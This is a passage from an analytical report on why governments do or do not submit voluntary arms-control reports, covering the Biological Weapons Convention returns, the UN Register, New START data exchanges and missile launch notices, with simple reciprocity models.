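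The most doubtful assumption is the term *v* × *s*. Every member of the Biological Weapons Convention can read the returns whether or not it sends one, so a government that only wants information has no need to submit its own. Other states' reporting gives a government a reason to report only if it has some further motive, such as embarrassment at being one of the few missing or a wish to keep a useful exchange going. If those motives are weak, the loop is weaker than the interviewees supposed.

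### Fear of exposure

The model treats cost as work, but a report can also be costly because of what it would reveal. South Africa is an example that does not involve a current secret. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, studied why governments avoid certain subjects in the treaty's meetings, and used as their main case South Africa's failure to revise its declaration of the apartheid-era biological weapons programme. The governments in office since 1994 had not run that programme, and the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had heard testimony about it in public in 1998. A correction would presumably have embarrassed South Africa more than it endangered it, which suggests that awkwardness can keep a declaration out of date after the secret is gone. (Rappert and Gould both took part in the Johns Hopkins interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

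*The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (Chalmers and Greene, 1999) found that nine of the 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had reported to the Register on 1997. Seven of them, all but South Africa and Cameroon, declared that they had traded no heavy weapons. Exporters listed deliveries to nine countries in the region, of which only Cameroon had reported. In Latin America, by contrast, countries that bought arms were more likely to report than those that did not.

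Some of the African buyers probably had something to hide, but not reporting concealed little because the sellers had already published the deliveries. These buyers also had more to write down than countries with nothing to declare, and several of them, including Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo, were at war in 1997.

Some governments keep their reports secret out of habit. Several people Shearer and colleagues interviewed wondered why governments withhold their biological returns from the public while disclosing similar or more sensitive facts in other reports. A few suspected that some governments did not know their returns were restricted, because an official had chosen that setting years earlier and nobody had looked at it since.

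### China, Taiwan and the UN Register

Political disputes can end reporting that a government had found manageable. China reported to the Register in each of its first five years, despite complaining that the requirements were close to burdensome and might harm its security. It then stopped, objecting in 1998 to footnotes in the United States' returns for 1996 and 1997 about arms deliveries to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a province of China. The footnote for 1997 listed 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles.

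In 1997, China protested US entries in the UN Register of Conventional Arms that listed transfers to Taiwan, and asked the UN to delete such entries in future. The UN printed the next one anyway, with a note that it took no position on the legal status of any territory. In November 1998, according to Deen (1998), in *United Nations*, China withdrew and said it would not return until the United States dropped the entries. Its delegate, Li Changhe, argued that the Register was for transfers between sovereign states and that listing Taiwan interfered in China's internal affairs.

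This quarrel was about reporting the arms sales rather than the sales themselves. In 1997 France delivered an estimated 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan, 62% of its arms exports that year. It left them out of its return, and no dispute over the Register followed. Chalmers and Greene thought there was a strong case for reporting such sales, since the Taiwan Strait was one of the likeliest places for a war. But they advised the United States to give up its Taiwan entries if it had to choose between them and China's participation.

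Seven years later the United States made that choice. Reaching Critical Will (2006), a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reported in August that a panel of government experts had recommended limiting the Register to UN members, which would exclude Taiwan. China repeated that it would return once a "certain country" stopped listing Taiwan, and the United States agreed that summer to stop, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Dips But Still Brisk in 2006*. The UN General Assembly endorsed the experts' recommendations on 6 December in its resolution *Transparency in armaments* (2006). China resumed reporting in 2007. The Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007* noted that the US return on that year's deliveries named 23 countries and left out Taiwan.

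*UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same reasons for China's departure and return. Because the two sides agree, this is the best-documented departure from any of the voluntary regimes. China returned after nine missed reports because the United States changed what it reported. Easier forms and practical help would not have brought China back, because it had no trouble filling in the form. The change meant that the Register no longer covered Taiwan, which by SIPRI's estimate had been the world's largest importer of major arms in 1997.

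The Register reached its highest participation, with more than 120 reports, while China was not reporting, so losing one major power did not start a general decline. China's absence may have affected Iran, however. Chalmers and Greene observed that Iran's reports had always matched those of its suppliers exactly, and that China was prominent among these suppliers. They wrote that nobody would think it a coincidence if Iran stopped reporting when China did. By 2007 Iran had not reported since 1999, though its reasons are unknown.

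### Disputes over scope

Governments also withhold reports when they disagree about what a regime should cover. Members of the Arab League, led by Egypt, refused for years to report to the Register because it omitted weapons of mass destruction, which in practice meant Israel's unacknowledged nuclear weapons. In 2007 Israel, which reported its arms trade, said it would not report its holdings or domestic purchases until more countries in the region took part.

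Russia currently objects to any widening of the Register. At the UN in October 2025, its delegate said others had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, including to determine the terms of arms embargoes, according to the UN's automatic transcript. A regime can thus lose support because others use its reports in ways a government objects to, as well as because nobody uses them.

In the biological regime, Russia has taken the opposite position on scope. In 2022 it proposed that members also declare military biological work abroad and factories that make animal vaccines. Several of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed considered the proposal politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate aid to poorer countries. One was interested in the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive. Russia has not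 refused to report over either question. But when members suspect one another's reasons for proposing changes, they have trouble updating a form that most of them consider out of date.

### Unable or unwilling

Scholars of international law and politics have long argued over whether governments that break agreements are unable or unwilling to keep them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued for inability in *On Compliance* (1993). They reasoned that governments negotiate the terms of their treaties and mostly intend to keep them, and attributed most failures to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to put a promise into practice. They recommended clarifying the rules and helping governments follow them, and considered sanctions expensive and rarely worth using.

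George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that a good record of compliance may only mean that governments sign agreements that require little of them. They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more the others need some means of punishing it. High compliance with a shallow agreement is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

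Much of the evidence about who sends reports fits the first view. Officials blame the workload and the vague status of the duty, and most of the governments with missing reports under the Arms Trade Treaty in October 2025 were among the poorest or smallest. But interviews probably overstate inability, because a diplomat will more readily say that a colleague's ministry is short of staff than that it prefers to keep quiet. Some important absences plainly have other causes. Saudi Arabia, a rich country that reports regularly on its laboratories, has never reported to the Register.

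The reports' contents fit the second view better. If the interviewees were right that governments leave out whatever might incriminate them, biological reporting is a shallow agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, and the growing number of returns is weak evidence that governments would be as forthcoming about something they wanted to keep secret. These scholars prescribe penalties, which a voluntary regime does not have. It can only ask for what members are already willing to give, or make them more willing.

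In 2007, 52 of the 93 governments that had reported to the Register by mid-August sent nil reports, but by 2020 such reports had almost stopped. Neither a lack of means nor a wish for secrecy convincingly explains this, because the form takes little work and reveals no secrets. The most likely explanation is indifference. The officials who knew about the form probably moved on, and their successors either did not hear of it or saw no reason to send it.

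Offering practical help is a rough way to find out why a government is not reporting. A government that could not report should start once it has training and a simpler form, and one that forgot may need only a reminder. A government that still sends nothing after getting help and a reminder has probably decided not to report.

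## Standard forms and help with filling them in

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange data on four subjects, but they had no forms for doing so. Experts from 39 countries met in Geneva the following spring to draft them. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the experts had to decide which laboratories a government should list and how far an outbreak must "deviate from the normal pattern" before a government should report it. They wrote forms for three of the subjects but not for the fourth, the publication of research.

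### What a form does

A standard form defines what governments should include in their reports. Without a shared definition, one government might list every hospital laboratory and another only its army's, and both could say they had been open. Identical questions also let readers compare one country's return with another's, or with the same country's return from the year before.

Keeping a form the same also saves work. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they start from the previous year's return and change only what is out of date. Each revision of the questions reduces that saving, which is a reason to be cautious about revising even old forms.

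Standard forms can also make a missing report easier to interpret. If only governments with something to report send one, a missing report may mean that the country has no relevant laboratory, that the responsible official has left, or that the government is hiding something. In 1991 the members added the cover sheet for nil reports, partly to encourage more states to take part. A country with no relevant activity can now report by ticking a few boxes, so it has little excuse for sending nothing. The benefit lasts only while such countries keep sending nil reports, and most of them stopped doing so for the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

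### The biological forms

The 1991 conference made the largest revision, adding three subjects and extending the questions on laboratories to cover national defence programmes. In 2011 the members deleted Form D and trimmed some of the others, and they have changed nothing since.

| Form | What a state reports | Agreed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover sheet | Whether it has nothing, or nothing new, to declare on each form | 1991 | States use the boxes in different ways |
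| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | 1986 | Misses risky work at lower levels |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | 1991 | States disagree about what "defence" covers |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 | The news is online months earlier |
| C | Policy on publishing research | 1986 | Public databases already list most papers |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, deleted 2011 | – |
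| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 | Lists laws without showing how officials apply them |
| F | Past weapons and defence programmes | 1991 | Old entries can stand uncorrected |
| G | Factories that make human vaccines | 1991 | Misses plants that only foreign regulators license |

### The Register's weapon categories

The Register's form is simpler because it counts objects. Its seven categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Most of the definitions use features an official can measure. For example, a battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a main gun of at least 75 millimetres. Governments have changed the definitions a few times. In 2003 they lowered the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres and added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles,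 and in 2016 they named armed drones as part of the aircraft category.

Measurable definitions don't remove every disagreement. An exporter that counts tanks when they leave port and an importer that counts them on arrival can enter the same delivery in different years. But two honest officials will seldom disagree about whether a vehicle is a tank, while they may well disagree about whether a vaccine study is biological defence, because that depends on the purpose of the work and often on which ministry pays for it. A question about "dangerous capabilities" on an AI form would cause the same difficulty.

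### Where the forms fail

Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that states differ over what qualifies as biological defence and that key terms change meaning in translation. A 2018 proposal would have clarified that Form A covers civilian programmes as well as military ones. A country that thinks the form covers only military programmes can leave out a large programme in its health ministry without intending to hide it.

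The BWC Implementation Support Unit reported in 2022 that states fill in the "nothing new to declare" box on the cover sheet in different ways, and that the sheet has no place for two of the sub-questions in Form A. The unit draws its statistics from this sheet, so these problems carry over into its figures on what states declare.

The form's questions are out of date because they were designed for the main worry of the 1980s, a secret state programme making germs in bulk, and so ask for details such as staff numbers and floor area. Researchers can now do at small scale some work that once needed a large plant. Much of the research that worries specialists also takes place below the highest level of containment, in laboratories that Form A may not capture. Listing all these laboratories would be a heavy task for a country with a big biotechnology sector, and interviewees thought it might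 be better to describe research programmes instead.

*Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), a briefing by the head of the support unit, calls the returns the Convention's only formal tool for transparency. Members worried about laboratories therefore tend to propose a new question for the forms. Between 2018 and 2020, members submitted ten working papers on the returns, with ideas ranging from vaccine plants licensed abroad to exports of genetically modified organisms, but agreed on none of them. One paper advised members to refine the existing forms and avoid large additions because of the extra work. Delegates raised the same concern about workload at the August 2025 meeting, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

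### Russia's question about work abroad

Russia wants Form A to include military biological work that a state carries out in other countries. In August 2025 its delegate argued that the states doing such work declare none of it, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2025). The form already covers defence programmes that a state controls, wherever they are. Russia's concern still has some basis, because a laboratory that one country's military pays for and another country runs could be missing from both countries' returns.

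Others distrust it because of what Russia has said about such laboratories. The US Defense Department has paid to improve public health and veterinary laboratories in Ukraine, under a programme originally set up to secure leftover Soviet weapons. Russia has accused the United States of using the laboratories for biological weapons. In November 2022 it asked the UN Security Council to investigate, and only China voted with it. Under Russia's wording, this aid could appear in an official return as military biological activity abroad. This helps explain why the interviewees feared for legitimate aid, and one also mentioned the risk of disinformation.

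Russia also wants Form G to cover animal vaccines, and that idea has met less resistance. At the same 2025 meeting, Britain said it could favour expanding Form G in line with "One Health", an approach that deals with human and animal disease together. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the information would be valuable, but others doubted that it would reveal much about compliance.

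The dispute has slowed even the discussion of how to revise the forms, since the working group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates disagreed in February 2026 over whether the group's report should list past proposals. Some would accept a list only if the paragraphs on other transparency measures had one too. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Russia was still pressing for its proposal in August, but that members agreed on the text about the returns on the session's last day. That agreement is provisional and binds nobody unless the group adopts its whole report. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

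### Contact points, reminders and training

Until 2006, governments got almost no help with their returns. The UN office that received them printed them all in their original languages, usually more than 1,000 pages, and sent copies to the members' missions. It had no explicit authority to send reminders, chase late returns or help anyone complete one. The 2006 review conference created the support unit and told each member to name a national contact point. The unit now sends a reminder three months before the April deadline.

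By January 2022, 129 governments had named a contact point. Only 92 had sent a return in 2021, so at least 37 governments with a contact point didn't report that year. The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament, published slides explaining the contact point's job to officials in Nepal, but Nepal sent no return from 2017 to 2021.

Feakes told the members in August 2025 that many officials named as contact points have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. The unit had polled contact points at a workshop in Geneva the year before, and about 60 answered. More than half needed two weeks or longer to prepare the return, and 42% had done the work for only one or two years. Nearly half wanted some guidance or a great deal of help. These officials had come to a workshop on the subject, so others may be even less prepared.

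The unit has responded mainly with training. From 2022 to August 2025 it held 55 events for 1,888 people from 145 member states, and experts from 22 countries described how they compile their own returns. The training is open to governments that ask for it.

Japan suggested that a country start with one form and add others later, which deals with the same problem by spreading out the work. BWPP (2023), a civil-society network that follows the Convention, gives the example of a country that sends only its list of laws, Form E, in the first year. Members had discussed the idea in 2012 and 2013 and agreed that a "less than perfect" first return should have no negative consequences. In 2025 several delegations stressed that partial returns should be transitional and that full returns remained the aim. No rule sets a deadline for moving to full returns.

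### Online portals and translation

In 2018 the support unit opened its first online platform, where states could fill in the forms on screen. Relatively few did, and the platform that replaced it in March 2024 lets them upload a finished PDF instead. States sent 21 returns (23% of the total) through the platform in 2021, and 30 of 102 (29%) by mid-August 2025. Most of the rest came by e-mail.

The return probably already exists as a document by the time anyone opens the website, because several ministries have had to approve it. Accepting PDFs saves retyping it, but loses some of the uniformity a form is meant to provide. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) point out in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that the mixture of scanned pages, fillable templates and free text makes it hard to compare countries or years.

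One proposal is for governments to use AI language models to extract facts from the relevant documents, check a draft against earlier returns and write a first version for officials to correct. As of March 2026, no government had been found using AI for its biological returns. The models can do this work, but a government would want to run them on its own secure system because much of the material is sensitive.

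The platform also controls who can read the returns. By August 2025 it had more than 440 registered users from 126 states, so nobody from the other 63 member states could log in to read restricted returns.

Translation has a similar limit. Two-thirds of the 437 returns sent from 2017 to 2021 were in English, 11% in Spanish, 10% in French, 8% in Russian, 3% in Arabic and 1% in Chinese. The estimate of $1 million a year for human translation presumably covers all six languages. For 100 returns, that is about 500 translations at $2,000 each. Translating only the non-English returns into English would require about 33 translations and cost nearly $70,000, but it wouldn't help officials who read only French or Arabic. Machine translation is much cheaper, but the platform relies on outside software and so can offer it only for public returns. About two-thirds of the 2025 returns were restricted.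 Interviewees also warned that a small wording error could make a country appear to be breaking the treaty.

### New templates under the Arms Trade Treaty

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty can file their yearly reports through an online tool, but few do. Nijs counts 13 of 71 reports filed that way for 2018 and 6 of 72 for 2025, though the same presentation elsewhere gives the 2025 total as 70. By contrast, governments quickly took up the treaty's 2021 template. For 2025, 55 used it, four used the 2016 version, three sent the Register's form and two sent something else. Officials evidently don't mind a new form if they can fill it in as an ordinary document.

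The new template has not made reports more punctual. On average, 44% arrived on time for 2015 to 2020, before the change, and 42% for 2021 to 2025. The share of members that had reported by each year's conference has been a few points higher since the change, but this could have several causes. The template's clearest benefit is a box that lets officials share a report with the Register without submitting it a second time.

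### Whether the help explains the rise in biological returns

Contact points and reminders, the oldest kinds of help, date from 2006, long before the rise in participation. The review conferences of 2011 and 2016 each noted only a small increase. The online platform cannot be the main cause of the rise either, since more than two-thirds of returns still arrive by other routes.

Training is a more likely explanation for the growth in reporting. The unit began holding online sessions in 2020 and 2021, and the number of returns rose from 92 in 2021 to 113 in 2024. Much of the growth seems to come from newcomers, the group the training was meant to reach. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. If most of these 27 newcomers have kept reporting, they could account for the whole increase in the yearly total.

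The unit's records show that El Salvador and the Maldives reported every year from their first return up to 2021, while the Dominican Republic stopped after two returns and Honduras after one. Smith and colleagues show that 18 members had reported at some point before 2020 and then sent nothing through mid-2025. They describe a similar pattern under Security Council Resolution 1540, where 185 of 193 governments sent the one initial report it requires, but only 124 have added information since.

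The effect of the training is also hard to separate from the effect of the interest that led governments to request it. A ministry that requests a workshop is probably already leaning toward reporting. The unit's figures don't compare trained countries with untrained ones, and few untrained countries are left for a comparison because 145 of the 189 members have been trained.

Other things changed in the same years. The Covid-19 pandemic made governments pay more attention to dangerous pathogens, and the working group has kept the returns on the agenda since 2023. Germany's delegate thought the unit had probably caused the rise by publishing participation figures. Reports to the Register and on military spending also increased after 2021, which suggests a wider cause, although the UN was encouraging governments to send those too. The number of biological returns that arrived by the deadline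 rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks because the 2020 deadline fell in the first weeks of the pandemic, when many offices had closed.

The training probably brought in a good share of the newcomers. Bhutan told the 2025 meeting that small countries lack steady technical capacity more than political will, and Smith and colleagues draw the same conclusion from earlier studies of biological reporting and Resolution 1540. Bhutan's own record also supports a more hopeful view, since it reported every year from 2017 to 2021.

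If staff turnover is as high as the Geneva poll suggests, though, the unit will have to train new officials every few years, and it depends on donors to pay for that. Feakes warned that losing the donations could reverse the recent progress, and suggested that members cover some of the cost from the Convention's regular budget. Iran replied that voluntary funds would be enough and that the training could be held online.

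## Reciprocity between rivals

Training and simpler forms help governments that are already willing to report. A rival that could easily report but sees no reason to reveal anything needs something in return. Under reciprocity, each side reports because the other does, and can stop if the other stops. The two sides need no court or inspectorate, because each enforces the bargain by withholding its next report.

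### Direct exchange and the common pool

Reciprocity is simplest when two governments report only to each other, because whichever stops first stands to lose the other's reports. The United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces on these terms for twelve years, and the US-China channel for AI incidents also involves only two governments.

Governments can read the biological returns and the UN Register without contributing to them. A government annoyed that Saudi Arabia never reports to the Register cannot withhold its own report from Saudi Arabia alone. When China left the Register over the Taiwan entries, it was protesting against one government but withheld its reports from all of them.

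The Hague Code of Conduct lies between the two. Its members notify one another through a shared platform before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), 145 countries subscribe, but the Code sets no deadline for notices and does not firmly define which launches they should cover. Only members can read the notices, which gives governments some reason to join, but members can read them however poor their own notices are.

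### The repeated game

Suppose two governments decide each year whether to send each other a report. Let *c* be a government's loss from sending a report, including staff time and any secrets it gives away, and let *b* be its benefit from receiving one. In any single year, each government does better by sending nothing, because it avoids *c* and its choice does not affect what it receives that year. But if *b* is larger than *c*, both do better when both report than when neither does.

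Repeating the exchange gives each side something to lose. Suppose that each government stops for good once the other has stopped, and that each values a gain next year at a fraction *w* of the same gain this year. A government that keeps reporting gains *b* − *c* this year, *w* times that next year, *w*² times that the year after, and so on, which adds up to (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*). A government that stops gains *b* this year, without the cost, and nothing afterwards. Reporting is therefore worthwhile if

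(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c* / *b*

With *c* = 2 and *b* = 5, the exchange lasts only if each government weights next year at least 0.4 times as much as this year. At 0.4, continuing is worth 3 / 0.6 = 5, the same as stopping. At 0.5 it is worth 6. At 0.3 it is worth only about 4.3, so the exchange collapses.

The weight has to reflect the chance that the exchange will end as well as the government's patience. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees an even chance that a war or a new president will end the exchange anyway, has an effective weight of 0.45. The value of the other side's report also depends on what a government could learn without it. If satellites and published budgets reduce *b* from 5 to 2.5, the required weight doubles to 0.8. Reciprocity is therefore a weak incentive for a secretive government whose rival already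 publishes most of what it would report.

### Late reports and false alarms

This calculation assumes that every report arrives. Suppose instead that each report has a 5% chance of being late, and that the other side treats a late report as a refusal and ends the exchange. With two parties, both reports arrive on time in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of years. At least one is late in the other 9.75%, so the exchange lasts 1 / 0.0975, or about ten years, on average. With twenty parties, all the reports arrive on time in only 36% of years, and the exchange lasts less than two years on average.

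| Parties | Chance of at least one late return in a year | Average life if one lapse ends the exchange | Average life with a second chance | Average life if half of late parties also miss the second chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10 years | 200 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 years | 80 years | 8 years |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 years | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 57 | 95% | 1.1 years | 7.5 years | 1.3 years |

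The fourth column shows the effect of a grace period. A late party gets a reminder and a new deadline, and again has a 5% chance of missing it. This makes a two-party exchange last about twenty times as long. The last column is more realistic, because a return that is late for lack of staff will probably still be late a month later. In that column, a grace period still doubles the life of a two-party exchange but does little for a group of twenty. To last, a large group therefore has to continue the exchange after a single lapse.

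Permanent rupture is also a harsher threat than the exchange needs. Suppose the injured government withholds just one report, while the one that lapsed sends its next report as usual, and then both resume. The government that lapsed saves *c* this year but loses *b* next year, which is worth *w* × *b* today. Lapsing is not worthwhile if *w* × *b* ≥ *c*, the same condition as before, *w* ≥ *c* / *b*. Withholding one report therefore deters a lapse whenever permanent rupture would, and a false alarm sacrifices one year's information instead of all of it. The weakness is that the government that lapsed must send a report and get nothing back. If it refuses, the two can end up punishing each other in turn.

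Grace periods work better for yearly declarations than for notifications. A warning of a missile test is useless after the missile has landed, so a government that has not received one can only call and ask.

### New START's data and notices

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It was a binding treaty with inspections rather than a voluntary regime, but no outside authority could compel either side to comply, so each relied on its own ability to retaliate.

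Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged a database of their missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads every March and September. Between those dates they notified each other when a listed item moved or changed status. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, for example, Russia had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could look for it. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. In 2011 both used all 18, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

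The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two directly linked offices in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The two governments agreed to open them in 1987. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports 21,727 New START notices in the treaty's first ten years, about six a day. Inspections stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic, but the two countries sent nearly 860 notices in roughly the six months after September 2020.

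Some of those messages must have been late or wrong. If one in 10,000 had looked like a refusal, there would have been two or three apparent refusals among the 25,000 or more messages exchanged by 2023, and in the strict version of the game any one of them would have ended the exchange. In practice, a missing notice was one gap in daily messages, and the two sides could raise it at the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was due to meet at least twice a year.

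Frequent exchanges also make reciprocity easier to sustain, because retaliation comes sooner. A government that values next year at only 0.3 of this year would abandon the yearly exchange in the example above. If the exchange were daily, the same government would value the next day at about 0.997 of the current one, far above the 0.4 that the exchange requires.

### Russia's suspension

Inspections were the first part of New START to fail, when Russia refused an American one in August 2022. Russia then would not hold the next meeting of the treaty's commission. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* noted that the data exchanges and notices continued through a full year of war in Ukraine. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and a week later the notices stopped.

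The American response was close to the strategy recommended for the game. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls the steps proportionate and reversible. Washington withheld its March data only after confirming that Russia would not send any, and in May it published its totals anyway. It kept sending Russia daily notices for three months after Russia's stopped, until 1 June. It told Moscow in advance and offered to reverse every step if Russia returned to compliance. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the measures upheld "the principle of reciprocity".

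Russia did not return. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association reported that Russia's foreign ministry had said in May that the suspension might be reversible, but only if the United States abandoned what the ministry called an aggressive policy. The Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* describes the end of the exchange as an attempt to discourage Western support for Ukraine. If so, withholding American data could do little to change Moscow's mind, because Moscow had not stopped in order to avoid the burden of reporting.

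The game can include this motive as a one-off political gain of *L* from stopping, which raises the required weight from *c* / *b* to (*c* + *L*) / (*b* + *L*). With the earlier numbers and *L* = 3, the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.625. The reports are useful as leverage because the other side values them, so a valued exchange is also tempting to break off.

The United States could only partly replace the information it lost. Under the treaty, Russia declared how many warheads it had at each missile and submarine base, and inspectors could pick a missile there and count its warheads. Without these declarations and inspections, the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) could not certify that Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit in 2024. The department judged that Russia was probably close to the limit and may at times have exceeded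 it by a small number. It still had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, so other intelligence made up for part of the loss.

### After the treaty expired

New START's fixed end date raised a further difficulty. If both sides know which report will be the last, the threat of losing the other side's future reports weakens as the end date approaches. The two sides had already used the treaty's one permitted extension, which ran to 5 February 2026.

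In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied and instead said it wanted a better treaty. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did too. Asked about an informal understanding, a senior State Department official said "I know of no such agreement", according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

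Only a conditional promise by one side remained, about numbers that neither side was reporting to the other. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

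### Launch notices since 1988

Washington and Moscow still notify each other of missile launches, an exchange that has outlasted all of this. On 31 May 1988, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed an agreement to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine. Each notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the impact area (Reagan Library, 1988). The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers transmit the notices, as they did for New START.

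Shortly after suspending New START, Russia pledged to keep sending these notices, and the United States made the same pledge. Bugos listed the 1988 agreement, and a 1989 one on notice of major nuclear exercises, as still working on both sides in mid-2023. A month after New START expired, the United States tested a Minuteman III missile. Asked whether Washington had given notice, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the 1988 agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). In August 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said it was still sending the United States such notices on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

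The two sets of notices are comparable because the same two rivals sent them through the same offices in the same years. Routine cannot explain why only the launch notices survived, since New START's notices were far more frequent. A more likely explanation is who benefits. According to the State Department's fact sheet, most New START notices served mainly to help each side verify the other's compliance, so they benefited the receiver. A launch notice also protects the sender, whose missile test might otherwise look like the start of a nuclear attack.

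If a government gains *a* from sending a report, regardless of what it gets back, the required weight falls to (*c* − *a*) / *b*. With *c* = 2, *b* = 5 and *a* = 1, the weight is 0.2. If *a* is 2 or more, the government has reason to report even if it expects nothing in return. A launch notice probably comes close to this, because it contains three facts, takes very little effort to send and reveals a test that the other side would detect anyway.

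China's behaviour is consistent with that. It tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific in July 2026 and warned several countries beforehand, although it does not subscribe to the Hague Code. The US State Department complained that the United States had received only a few hours' warning, with too little detail. On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches, including the missile class, launch area and direction (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China's ambassador called the statement political and said that China's past notices had been voluntary and created no obligation.

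China has a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it will commit to warning a partner that makes the same commitment in return, while keeping its warnings to everyone else optional. Its interest in avoiding an accident seems enough to produce some warning, and a reciprocal agreement may make that warning early and detailed.

### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document's yearly exchange of military data shows reciprocity among the 57 states of the OSCE, which include Russia and Ukraine. By the table's arithmetic, an exchange of that size would last about a year if a single lapse ended it. But the exchange survived six absences in 2023, and SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026) lists the Document as in force on 1 January 2026.

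The exchange can last because its members keep reporting when others stop. A state that withheld its data from an absent member would also withhold it from its allies and neighbours, who are probably the main reason it reports. But this tolerance puts little pressure on members who stay away. The Document also failed when members most needed it. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia to explain the troops massing on the border. Russia did not attend the meeting that Ukraine requested, and it invaded days later.

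### Reciprocity or good relations

Rivals may exchange reports only while they are on decent terms, in which case the reports reflect the relationship and reciprocity has no effect of its own. New START partly supports this. Its data exchange ended over Ukraine rather than over data quality, and careful retaliation did not restore it.

But the reports do not simply stop when relations worsen. Russia and the United States kept exchanging New START data after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and for a year after its full invasion of Ukraine. India and Pakistan exchanged intense cross-border fire in May 2025, but the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium still counted their agreement on missile data as operational in August 2026. Russia and the United States have also kept notifying each other of launches through some of their worst relations since the Cold War.

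The exchanges that survive bad relations have a narrow scope and deal with a danger that both sides share. *End of New START*, published by the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, observes that almost all nuclear and conventional arms agreements have lapsed, leaving a few limited confidence-building measures. There are too few cases to separate the effects of the two features, which tend to occur together because a message meant only to prevent a misunderstanding is usually short. Routine seems to help an exchange survive mistakes, but it did not protect New START's notices from a political decision to stop them.

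It is harder to tell how much reciprocity has helped the surviving exchanges last. If sending launch notices makes the sender safer, each side might continue even if the other stopped. Nobody can test this for the 1988 agreement, because neither government has stopped. Reciprocity matters more for exchanges like New START's database, where each side gives up information useful to the other, and these exchanges have also proved easier to break off.

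### How withdrawal spreads

When rivals follow a rule of "I stop if you stop", a refusal in one agreement can lead to a refusal in the next. *New START Expiry* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, traces a series of exits: the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia has left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. After the 2019 exit, Russia said it would not deploy the banned missiles as long as the United States did not. In August 2025 it said it was no longer bound by that restraint, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

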